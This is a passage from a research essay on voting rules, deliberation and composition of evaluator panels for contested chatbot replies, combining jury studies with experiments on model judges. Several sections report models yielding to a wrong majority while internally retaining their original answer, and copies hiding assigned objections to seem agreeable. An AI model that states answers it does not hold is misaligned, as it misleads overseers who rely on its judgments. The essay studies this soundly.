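| Veto by four of 14 | 4.4% | 2.8% |

The repairs recovered votes that the software could not read, for instance because a judge had misquoted the comment, and reduced the share of missing votes from 9.7% to 3.5%. On the same votes, the veto's lead was 10.4 points before the repairs and two points after them. Comparing 14.8% with 2.8% would exaggerate that lead, because the first figure comes from the original votes and the second from the repaired ones. The researchers also needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best threshold, so that threshold may do worse on new material.

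A panel can have a small maximum error and still misjudge many individual comments. Under the veto rule, the panel approved 95.5% of valid comments but caught only 30.9% of invalid ones. Suppose there are 1,000 comments, of which 925 are valid. The panel wrongly rejects about 42 valid comments and wrongly approves about 52 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so it estimates that 93.5% of the comments are valid, when 92.5% are. But almost two-thirds of the 65 comments it rejects are valid. A developer could use such a panel to compare models, but would need further review before blocking the replies it rejects.

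Lowering the threshold for rejection catches more bad outputs but also rejects more good ones. All 14 judges approved about 58% of the valid comments, so a single-judge veto would have rejected up to 42% of them. Requiring all 14 judges to reject a comment would have caught only 2% of the invalid ones. The next table compares these results with those of 14 judges who each independently catch 25% of invalid comments.

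| Negative votes needed to reject | Invalid comments approved | If errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | more than 25% | 2% |
| 4 | 69% | 52% |
| 7 (majority rule) | 81% | 96% |
| 14 | 98% | almost 100% |

Because the judges tended to miss the same invalid comments, changing the threshold made less difference than it would have with independent judges. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so even a one-judge veto would not have caught them. Jain and colleagues got better estimates by measuring how often each judge made each kind of mistake and correcting for it. With expert labels for five of the models, this reduced the maximum error on the remaining one to 1.2% on average.

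*When Consensus Acquits* describes a related reason to distrust unanimity. If someone may have captured the judges, so that they no longer decide independently, a unanimous guilty verdict could reflect either strong evidence or the capture, so a verdict with some dissent is easier to trust. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. Unanimous verdicts from model judges deserve similar suspicion even if nobody has captured the models, because their errors are correlated.

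### What happens when a panel hangs

Any rule that requires more than a simple majority needs a default for cases in which neither side gets enough votes. On the assisted-dying reply, the default matters far more than the votes, because random panels hang 91% of the time when ten of twelve votes are required. The developer blocks the reply 92% of the time if a hung panel means rejection, even though most of the public accepts it, but the reply goes through 99.7% of the time if a hung panel means approval.

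Courts also have a default when a jury hangs. They declare a mistrial, and the prosecution may then retry the case, offer a plea deal or drop the charges. Diamond and colleagues add that the two sides can learn something useful from a close split, and that it can encourage them to settle. A developer could similarly treat a hung panel as a sign that the output is contested. The developer might then send the reply to a larger panel, publish the vote, or look for a version that more people accept, but would still have to decide what the chatbot should tell users in the meantime.

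Another option is to relax the rule as deliberation goes on. The American Bar Association's 2005 principles recommend unanimity in civil cases wherever feasible, but would allow a verdict by five-sixths of the jury after a reasonable period of deliberation. An evaluator panel could first seek unanimity and later accept ten votes out of twelve. If members know this in advance, though, the majority may just wait for the threshold to drop.

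A voting rule also needs a default for missing votes, especially with model judges. If all 14 judges answer, requiring four negative votes to reject is equivalent to requiring eleven positive votes to approve. But if ten judges approve, one rejects and three return answers that the software can't read, the reply passes under the first rule but fails under the second. Jain and colleagues' majority rule was of the second kind. It counted a comment as invalid unless eight judges approved it, which explains why missing votes hurt it so much. A developer should report unreadable votes separately or ask the judge again, so that a formatting error doesn't count as an objection.

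### Choosing a threshold for contested outputs

Four was the right threshold for the Python comments when judged against experts' labels of valid or invalid. Jain and colleagues leave subjective tasks, where human judges may disagree, to future work. The assisted-dying reply has no such correct label, and treating the public's majority view as one would again count the 40% who object as mistaken.

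A veto among models also compensates for their tendency to approve bad work, whereas a veto in a random sample of the public protects minorities. The threshold determines how large a minority must be to be protected. If any four of 14 randomly chosen people can reject a reply, the panel has a 4% chance of blocking a reply that 90% of the public accepts, a 48% chance of blocking one that 75% accepts, and an 88% chance of blocking the assisted-dying reply. Experiments cannot establish which of these results is fair.

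A developer could still use Jain and colleagues' method after making that choice. Suppose it decides that at least 75% of the public should accept a reply. It could use ratings from a large random sample to find which test replies meet this standard, then look for the number of negative model votes that best separates them from the rest. If the models approve replies unanimously whether 60% or 95% of people accept them, no vote threshold will work, and the developer will need to ask people.

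## What discussion does to holdouts and to the group

A decision rule counts members' final votes, which discussion can change. Suppose three of twelve panel members reject the assisted-dying reply before discussion, and nobody rejects it afterwards. The verdict is then unanimous under any rule, and the developer needs to know why the objections disappeared. The three may have heard a good argument, or they may have conformed, meaning they changed their stated answer because others gave a different one, not because of the others' reasons.

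### The first-ballot majority usually wins

Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed juries' first ballots from interviews and compared them with the final verdicts. The side with the most votes on the first ballot had won more than 90% of the time. Devine and colleagues call this one of the most robust findings in jury research, and later studies of real and mock juries have replicated it.

The interviews have two weaknesses. Jurors already knew how the case had ended when they recalled the first vote, which may have affected their memories. The first ballot also doesn't always come before discussion. In the experiment by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, 28% of the mock juries voted as soon as they sat down, but 35% talked at length first. Some first ballots therefore already reflect persuasion or pressure.

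Devine and colleagues also pooled studies, mostly of mock juries in criminal cases, that recorded both the starting votes and the verdict. The table shows some of the splits.

| Starting votes (guilty–not guilty) | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11–1 | 25 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 10–2 | 17 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| 6–6 | 38 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
| 2–10 | 14 | 0% | 93% | 7% |
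| 5–1 | 164 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 365 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3–3 | 447 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2–4 | 344 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1–5 | 193 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

Among the twelve-person juries in this collection that began divided, with a majority on one side, and reached a verdict, the majority won 115 times out of 124, or 93%. No majority of nine or more lost. But another 65 juries hung, which mock juries do more often than real ones. Counting those, the majority won only 61% of the time.

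The 90% figure fits a majority that pressures holdouts into giving in, but it fits a majority that has the better arguments almost as well. Suppose each of twelve jurors independently has a 70% chance of forming the correct impression of the evidence. When such a jury starts with a majority, that majority is right 96% of the time. A jury that always reached the correct verdict through discussion would therefore side with its initial majority in 96% of those cases, while a jury whose holdouts always gave in would do so in 100%.

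Experiments on jury deliberation find that both what jurors say and the size of each faction influence votes. In one that Devine and colleagues describe, mock juries considered three charges in turn. What jurors said helped to explain their votes most on the first charge, and faction size mattered more on the later ones. In another experiment, jurors changed their votes slowly at first, then faster as the jury neared agreement, and they rarely changed back. The first change of vote predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did.

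Stasser and others (1984) separated the effect of arguments from the effect of numbers more directly. They set up juries with a two-thirds majority and had two members of that majority argue for the opposite verdict. The other jurors changed their votes according to how many arguments they heard for each side, not the initial split. This is good evidence that arguments matter, but it doesn't show that jurors follow the better arguments. In an ordinary jury, the larger faction has more people to think of arguments, so it will usually produce more of them even if it is wrong.

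Better evidence is a less likely explanation when the output is contested. It can persuade a member who thinks the assisted-dying reply misstates Oregon law, but probably not one who objects to assisted dying itself.

### Why one ally matters more than the size of the majority

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes go along with a group's answer even when it is obviously wrong. A participant sat with seven to nine other people, and each said aloud which of three lines matched a target line. The others were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Participants went along with them about 32% of the time. When one of the others gave the correct answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%, according to Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

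In Asch's experiments, adding people to the majority made little difference. Calabresi and colleagues summarize his findings as showing that two people stood up to a majority of any size much better than one person did to a majority of three. They also quote Kalven and Zeisel, who similarly thought that one or two jurors could hold out to the end only if they "had companionship at the beginning of deliberations".

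In *Williams*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a lone dissenter on a jury split 5–1 could resist as well as two dissenters on a jury split 10–2, because the proportions are the same. In the table above, juries that started 5–1 for guilt convicted 83% of the time and those that started 10–2 convicted 65% of the time, which fits Asch's findings better than the Court's reasoning. But only 17 juries started 10–2, and there was no such difference when the majority favored acquittal.

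An ally could help a dissenter by showing that disagreement is acceptable and by giving a second opinion that the majority may be wrong. Asch's participants could see the lines for themselves, so learning that disagreement was acceptable probably helped them more than the second opinion did. That benefit should carry over to value questions, where a dissenter may be sure of her view but still dislike being the only person to hold it.

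Random panels often produce lone dissenters. When a six-person panel includes someone with an objection that 10% of the public shares, that person is alone about three-quarters of the time. On a twelve-person panel, they are alone about half the time.

### Shifts toward leniency and severity

Discussion can also move the whole group in one direction. In *Asymmetric Influence in Mock Jury Deliberation* (1988), MacCoun and Kerr combined 12 studies of criminal cases that recorded jurors' votes before deliberation. Juries convicted 67% of the time when two-thirds of their members initially favored conviction, but acquitted 94% of the time when two-thirds favored acquittal. Devine and colleagues' larger collection gives nearly the same figures (69% and 96%) for six-person juries that reached a verdict.

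Evenly split juries show this tilt most clearly. Of the six-person mock juries that started 3–3 and reached a verdict, 78% acquitted. A likely reason is that, under the criminal standard of proof, a juror who wants to acquit only has to raise one reasonable doubt, while a juror who wants to convict has to remove them all.

Real juries may not lean strongly toward acquittal when their first ballot is evenly split. Kalven and Zeisel found that five of ten such juries convicted, and a later field study found that 71% of 24 did. These samples are small, and jurors reported the first-ballot votes from memory.

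Civil juries can shift the other way. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 jury-eligible people. Jurors first judged privately how severely to punish a company and how much it should pay in punitive damages. Groups of six then deliberated and agreed on an answer. The agreed sum was systematically higher than the median of the members' private figures, and in 27% of juries it was at least as high as the highest private figure. The researchers thought this happened because it is easier to argue for a larger award than for a smaller one.

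When juries rated the severity of punishment on a numerical scale, discussion pushed high ratings higher and low ratings lower. Devine and colleagues cite several other studies in which jurors' median preferred award predicted the jury's award well. The two findings are compatible because juries with higher medians can give higher awards even if every jury ends up above its own median.

An evaluator panel's instructions could produce either shift. If the policy says to reject a reply whenever there is serious doubt, members who want to reject the assisted-dying reply have the easier argument, and a panel split 6–6 may move toward rejection. If members rate the reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, a panel that starts at 4 may reach 5 after discussion. A developer can detect these shifts only if it collects members' private votes before the discussion and compares them with the final result.

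### Models facing a unanimous majority

Model judges tend to make the same mistakes before they exchange a word, as Kohli found. Conformity can make them agree even more.

Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models a version of Asch's test. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again with seven other responses in its prompt, all giving the same wrong answer. The questions ranged from a text version of Asch's line comparisons to science problems and logic puzzles. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, well below the human figure.

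The researchers then told each model that its peers belonged to its own group or to a different one. The groups were AI systems and humans in some trials, model families in others, and just "Blue" and "Green" in others. The table gives the average share of trials in which the model adopted the wrong answer, with and without an ally who answered correctly.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
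| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

In Asch's experiments, an ally cut conformity by more than four-fifths. In Soffer and colleagues' study of models, an ally from the same group as the majority made no real difference, and an ally from the other group made the model more likely to adopt its own group's wrong answer. The earlier studies they cite also have mixed results on whether a correct ally helps a model, so a developer can't assume that adding one will help a dissenting model judge resist the majority.

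Labels with no bearing on the question strongly affected how often the model conformed to a wrong majority. When the model was labeled Group Blue and the majority Group Green, conformity fell from 13.3% to 4.2%. Describing the majority as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, and describing it as not safety-aligned lowered conformity to 6.2%.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved the basic rate, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels. But other research cited by Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning also makes models less willing to accept a correct consensus, so it may weaken all peer influence, including the kind a developer wants.

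### Yielding without being persuaded

When a model does switch, we can't tell from the new answer alone whether anything else has changed. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for traces of the old answer inside the model. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. Scripted peers then all gave an answer, such as Rome, that fits a different intermediate step.

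As the model began its second answer, the researchers examined its internal activations with the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words the model is close to producing. They checked whether the original intermediate step ("Spain") ranked among the top 100 candidates more often than an unrelated one. A score of 0 means it did not, and the maximum score is 1. The scores below are for models that had given in to three peers.

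| Model | Gave in, own earlier answer visible | Trace of original step | Gave in, own earlier answer hidden | Trace of original step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When their own earlier answer was hidden, all four models still represented the original step while stating the majority's answer. This doesn't mean that they believed the original step, because a model that reads a question about the Sagrada Familia may compute "Spain" whatever it goes on to write, and the models also represented the step behind the peers' answer. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the two Qwen models. Artificially strengthening the original step brought back the original answer in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger,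 compared with 8% and 9% when the researchers strengthened an unrelated step. Strengthening the original step had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

Unanimity among models can thus overstate how far they agree, but reading their activations is no substitute for counting votes. Ni and Zou let copies of each model debate freely and inferred their answers from their activations after the first round of discussion. The inferred answers were no more accurate than the stated ones.

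Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate conformity from persuasion using only the models' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept the 1,040 that had complete records and split the copies. Each copy then answered those questions again under three separate conditions: reconsidering on its own, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

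Copies of a model changed 37% of their answers when simply asked to reconsider. Without this comparison, researchers would have attributed many of those changes to the influence of the other copies. Of the answers they kept, the copies switched 29% to another copy's answer after seeing what the others had chosen, and another 15% only after also seeing the others' reasoning. Hao and colleagues treat the 29% as conformity, though some of it may be chance. On a harder set of questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to the same question 22% of the time when the researchers just asked it again.

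Both kinds of switch corrected some errors and introduced others. Of the 960 that followed from seeing answers alone, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Of the 487 that required reasoning, 146 corrected an error and 166 introduced one. So the arguments did change GPT-4o's answers, but slightly more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

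In a further test, the researchers selected cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it one peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasons and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. Two other models also adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with a false explanation. A developer therefore can't assume that a changed vote is sound just because it followed an argument.

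The copies' majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether they had seen each other's reasoning or each had reconsidered alone, and reconsidering alone used far less text. These were copies of one model, and discussion may help diverse panels more.

Members who are right can persuade a wrong majority during discussion, but only if they voice their disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) argues that this explains why some studies of model discussion find large benefits and others find none.

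### When models refuse to move

In other experiments, models hardly change their positions. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, had models act out the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a young man accused of murder. Twelve copies of a model each played one juror. Each copy's prompt described its character's job, biases, speaking style and main arguments, and usually the character's first vote. The copies voted every twelve turns, and Ersoz declared the jury hung after three votes in a row without a change.

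Seventeen of the 18 runs ended with a hung jury. GPT-4o juries averaged about one changed vote per run. Llama-4-Scout juries averaged two, and six when prompted to weigh all the evidence fairly and not cling to their first instinct. The only verdict, an acquittal, came from a Llama jury whose characters had no assigned first vote.

Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o was more rigid because OpenAI trained it more heavily to follow human preferences. But the two models differ in many other ways, and each version of the experiment was run only three times. The film is also an odd standard for comparison, because none of the 25 juries in the data above that started 11–1 for guilt went on to acquit. The models differed from people in that their lone dissenter didn't give in either, whereas 92% of the human juries that started this way convicted.

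*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) found the opposite. Twenty copies of a model discussed a social norm or policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. YS instructed 16 of them to oppose it privately and four to support it. The 16 stated their objections in private, but in the group discussion 64% to 94% of them, depending on the model, sounded supportive or neutral.

The prompt in YS told the opponents that they wanted to fit in and that most people seemed to support the policy. Without either statement, conformity was still 52% to 92%. When one extra participant then openly criticized the policy and asked whether anyone agreed, open opposition rose sharply in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models. The scoring relied on keywords and counted neutral remarks as conformity, but it matched human judgments 82% of the time and tended to underestimate conformity.

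GPT-4o took part in three of these studies, so its behavior shows how much depends on the setup.

| Study | Task | What the model was working from | Result for GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao and colleagues | Answer multiple-choice questions | Its own answer and those of four copies | Switched 29% of otherwise stable answers to a peer's |
| YS | Discuss a policy in a group | An assigned objection and a wish to fit in | 87% of opponents hid their objection |
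| Ersoz | Argue a murder case as a film character | A character with fixed biases and arguments | About one changed vote per jury |

Prompts explain much of the contrast. A copy of GPT-4o told to play a stubborn juror is following its instructions when it refuses to change its position, and so is one that stays quiet because it was told to play a juror who wants to fit in. A judge on an evaluator panel usually has no assigned persona, so the study by Hao and colleagues is the closest of the three to real use. A developer that gives its judges personas to make them more diverse should expect some of the rigidity that Ersoz found.

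The type of question probably matters too. A model that is unsure of a factual answer can treat its peers' answers as evidence, but the film's jurors all had the same case file, and each had a prepared interpretation of it.

The studies also use different measures. Soffer and colleagues counted how often one model gave in, while Ersoz counted how often twelve models reached unanimity, which a single holdout can prevent. If the lone dissenter in an 11–1 split gave in 13% of the time and nobody else moved, 87% of such juries would hang. So a model panel can hang almost every time even if its members conform at the rate Soffer and colleagues measured.

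### Speaking order and moral verdicts

Most of these experiments used questions with correct answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, instead used 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated who was to blame for up to four rounds. The models were instructed to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to reach a consensus.

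In the parallel version, two models gave their verdicts at the same time and saw each other's answers only before the next round. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. In those same debates, Claude changed its first verdict 28% of the time and Gemini 41%.

In the sequential version, the second model received the first one's verdict before giving its own, and GPT-4.1 became the most conformist of the three models. The order affected how often GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed on the same dilemmas. They agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. In the parallel version, they agreed in the first round in 66% of cases.

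Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing that verdict by 9.2. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or practically no effect, for Claude. If GPT-4.1 had a 20% chance of accepting the assisted-dying reply on its own (odds of 1 to 4), one earlier vote to accept would raise that chance to about 70% (odds of 2.3 to 1).

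Models that reached a consensus also came to cite more of the same values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. This may be because one model persuaded another, or because a model that adopts another's verdict copies its justification too. The researchers note that newer models, which reason before they answer, may behave differently.

Voting order affects people as well. In an experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, evenly split mock juries acquitted 75% of the time when the jurors who favored acquittal voted first, 61% when those who favored conviction voted first, and 69% when everyone voted at once. If the first three jurors all voted guilty in an early poll, a fourth juror who favored acquittal was five times as likely to switch as one who voted at the same time as the others.

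### Safeguards for dissent

These findings suggest several ways to protect a holdout on an evaluator panel. Researchers have tested some of them, but almost never on people judging contested AI outputs.

| Safeguard | Evidence from people | Evidence from models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect votes privately before discussion | Tested on mock juries | Tested, including on moral dilemmas |
| Hide who the other members are | Indirect evidence from Asch-style experiments | Tested on questions with correct answers |
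| Show reasons but hide the tally | Untested in these studies | Untested in these studies |
| Avoid lone dissenters | Tested on mock juries | Tested, with mixed results |
| Keep written dissents | Untested in these studies | Untested in these studies |

Private first votes have the best support. They remove the effect of speaking order from the first ballot, but they don't protect anyone once the discussion starts, so the final vote should be private too. Devine and colleagues recommend secret ballots for juries for this reason, and also suggest reminding jurors that an earlier vote doesn't bind them. The effect of private voting on deadlock is less clear. In one experiment, public voting in close cases made six-person juries hang less often than private voting did, but twelve-person juries hang more often.

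A developer using model judges must also decide whether to show each judge its own earlier vote. In Ni and Zou's study, hiding it made three of the four models more likely to give in, especially the smallest Qwen model, but made Llama less likely to. This comparison was exploratory, so a developer should repeat it with its own judges.

Hiding identities means leaving out names, job titles, model families and credentials. For people, the best evidence is a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite. Conformity to an obviously wrong answer rose to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another. Members of a panel on assisted dying may still want to say that they are nurses or have a disability, because that experience is part of their argument, and they could choose to reveal it.

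In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested how seeing other people's opinions affects a model judge. Six judges rated the same answers twice, once alone and once alongside the views of several named people. The ratings changed, but different judges reacted in opposite directions, so a developer can't correct for the effect by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. It should instead hide other people's views from a judge when it wants an independent rating. Unlike a panel judging contested outputs, these judges graded answers to questions with known solutions, and the people whose views they saw had influenced the answers rather than served as fellow panelists.

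None of these experiments hid the tally while showing the reasons, as the test suggested earlier with the nurse's objection would. Showing only the reasons would be the most direct protection against pressure from numbers. The developer can do this easily in writing by merging duplicate arguments and presenting one list for each side, but in a spoken discussion members would soon work out the count.

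To avoid leaving a dissenter alone, a developer can use a larger panel, or use the private votes to decide who talks to whom. Kameda and Sugimori (1995), in a study that Devine and colleagues describe, gave a death-penalty case to six-person mock juries that were split 4–2. Half of the juries first met in two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, where they outnumbered the third person. None of these juries chose the death penalty, but most of them hung. Juries that met as a single group usually chose the death penalty. Meeting in a small group first thus helped two dissenters hold off a majority twice their size. A developer that groups members this way should disclose it, because the arrangement favors the minority.

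For models, the number of peers on each side may matter more than having an ally. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four peers, its accuracy was 6% if none of them was right, 14% if one was, and 61% if two were. The second correct peer also turned a 3–1 majority into a tie, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having an ally.

Telling a model to think independently is a weaker remedy. Hao and colleagues tried this on the fifth of answers they predicted were most likely to change to match a peer's. The instruction reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. It worked much better when the researchers used the correct answers to identify the at-risk cases, but developers who need a panel don't have those answers.

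Written dissents would help the developer even if they changed no votes. The outvoted jurors in the Arizona Project had their say, but the verdicts did not record their objections. In Wang and colleagues' model panels, the moderator records the objections that remain. Each member could write down an objection before the discussion and afterwards mark it as answered, withdrawn or still standing, with a sentence explaining why. If someone votes to accept the assisted-dying reply but leaves her objection standing, the developer has a sign of conformity that the vote alone would not show. Researchers could test this approach by randomly assigning panels to keep such a record or not, then asking every member to vote again in private a week later. If written dissents reduce conformity, fewer members of the panels that kept a record should return to their original vote.

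## Whether the panel's composition changes its verdicts

Private votes and written dissents protect an objection only if someone on the panel holds it. A developer who takes these precautions with twelve people of similar backgrounds could still miss what a hospice nurse knows about patients who change their minds.

Supporters of mixed panels claim that members of different groups vote differently, so the mix affects the count. They also claim that a mixed group deliberates differently, whatever its members think at the start, and that people accept a mixed panel's verdict more readily. This last claim could be true even if the other two were false. In the experiment by Martel and colleagues, Americans preferred representative or politically balanced panels to panels of ordinary platform users, without seeing any evidence that the mix improved decisions. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity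 and Group Decision Making*, notes that courts' main reasons for requiring representative juries likewise have less to do with the quality of verdicts than with the rights of defendants and jurors and the legitimacy of the system.

### How well group membership predicts a vote

Jurors' race, gender, education and income are weak predictors of their votes. Many researchers looked for such patterns after the early 1970s rise of "scientific jury selection", the use of social science research to choose favorable jurors. But Devine and colleagues concluded that few if any juror characteristics predict verdict preferences well. The strength of the evidence matters much more. In experiments that varied it, conviction rates differed by 24 to 70 percentage points between the weak and strong versions of a case.

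Demographic traits may look like weak predictors of verdicts partly because the same trait has opposite effects in different trials. Juries tend to favor defendants who resemble them. In one field study, White-majority juries were much more likely to convict Hispanic defendants than White ones, while Hispanic-majority juries tended to do the opposite. An average over all defendants would hide both effects. The bias can also reverse when the evidence is strong. In a mock-jury experiment with a Black defendant, jurors on White-majority juries were more likely to vote to convict when the evidence was weak, but jurors on Black-majority juries tended to be harsher when the evidence clearly pointed to guilt.

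Some attitudes and personality traits predict votes more consistently. Across 20 studies that Devine and colleagues cite, authoritarianism, a tendency to be rigid, conventional and deferential to authority, correlated at 0.11 with jurors' verdict preferences. A measure of authoritarian views about the law correlated at 0.19. Even the higher correlation explains only about 4% of the variation in those preferences.

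A group vote can magnify such small differences. If people with one outlook vote to convict 55% of the time and people with another 45% of the time, a majority of eleven independent voters from the first group will convict 63% of the time, compared with 37% for the second. That may be one reason experiments find large effects when they fill whole juries with one type of person. Mock juries made up entirely of highly authoritarian people recommended prison sentences more than twice as long as juries with none. Few real juries are so uniform, and no study in the review tested the effect on real juries.

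### One Black member in the jury pool

The best evidence that composition changes real verdicts comes from *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012), which studied felony trials held in Florida between 2000 and 2010. The study compared jury pools, the groups from which courts pick jurors, because lawyers help decide who serves on the jury itself. A pool's racial mix varied from day to day depending on who had been summoned, so chance largely determined which defendants faced an all-White pool.

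| Jury pool | Conviction rate, Black defendants | Conviction rate, White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Black member | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

After adjustment for other differences between trials, juries drawn from all-White pools convicted Black defendants at a rate an estimated 16 percentage points higher than White defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. White defendants were convicted slightly more often with these mixed pools, so the pools were not simply more lenient.

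The size of the effect is surprising because a jury pool is several times larger than a jury, so a pool's only Black member often did not serve. Perhaps a Black juror who did serve had a large influence. A Black candidate could also affect who else served, because a lawyer who uses a challenge to remove one person has fewer left for others. Conviction rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show which verdicts were correct, but it is hard to defend a system in which a defendant's chances depend on who happened to be called for jury duty.

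The closest equivalent for an evaluator panel would be treating similar replies about different groups differently. A developer could check for this by having panels with different members judge pairs of replies that are identical except for the patient's religion or disability, then comparing the panels' results.

### How a mixed jury deliberates

Sommers tested the claim about deliberation by showing 29 six-person mock juries a videotaped trial of a Black man accused of injuring White victims, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006). Fourteen juries were all White, and 15 had four White members and two Black members. Most participants had reported for jury duty in a Michigan county, and Carlton Fields' *Rating the Performance of Diverse Juries* adds that a smaller group had answered newspaper ads.

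The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-White ones. They discussed about 30 facts of the case instead of 26 and made about four factual errors instead of seven. The Black jurors' contributions don't fully explain these differences, because Sommers found that White jurors cited more facts, made fewer errors and were more willing to discuss racism when they sat on a mixed jury. They were also more lenient toward the defendant before deliberations began.

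The two kinds of jury reached similar final verdicts. But with so few juries, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference in conviction rates only if it was roughly 50 percentage points or more. The study therefore provides good evidence about deliberation but little about verdicts.

Earlier work suggests that the benefit could extend to questions of value. Sommers describes an experiment in which White participants discussed child labor or capital punishment in small groups. Those whose group included a Black person working with the researchers later wrote essays showing more complex thinking about the issue. But mixed groups tend to have more conflict and lower morale, and are most likely to perform worse when the task is simple or calls for a single answer. A mixed panel may therefore help more in judging the moral side of the assisted-dying reply than its legal statements.

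Differences in attitude, like differences in race, affect deliberation. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, some mock juries contained only people willing to impose the death penalty, while others also included people who were not. Members of the juries that included both groups remembered the evidence better afterwards.

White jurors could react to a mixed jury only because they could see who was on it. Hiding panel members' identities may protect dissenters from pressure, but it could also remove part of the benefit that Sommers found. A panel whose members vote alone online would lose that part. A developer could test this by telling only some panels who their members are and comparing how many factual errors each panel makes.

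### Raters of chatbot conversations

The closest data for AI outputs come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the researchers counted the conversation as unsafe in that rater's view.

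The researchers planned to recruit equal numbers of raters from twelve groups, formed by combining three age groups with four ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were fairly balanced by ethnicity (25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial) but less balanced by age (49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people).

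The quality check changed the panel's composition. It removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. Many of the removed raters were probably careless, but someone who honestly finds nothing unsafe in any conversation would also give every conversation the same label. A developer should therefore check whether its quality rules exclude a point of view.

Choosing between experts and the public made a large difference. An in-house safety expert's label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. The expert called 30% unsafe that the majority considered safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. Part of the gap may reflect training, since these experts write the rating guidelines. Even so, a developer that balances its raters by age and ethnicity and then relies on expert labels would overrule the majority on about a third of these conversations.

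### When combinations of traits matter

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used the DICES ratings to test whether members of a group agree more with one another than with people outside it. They measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They then compared members with outsiders using a similar measure, and divided the first result by the second to get the group association index. An index above 1 means that members share a distinctive view, and an index below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders than with one another.

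| Group (number of raters) | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men (47) | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women (57) | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White raters (25) | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men (9) | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women (16) | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latine women (12) | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women (16) | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
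| Asian women (9) | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

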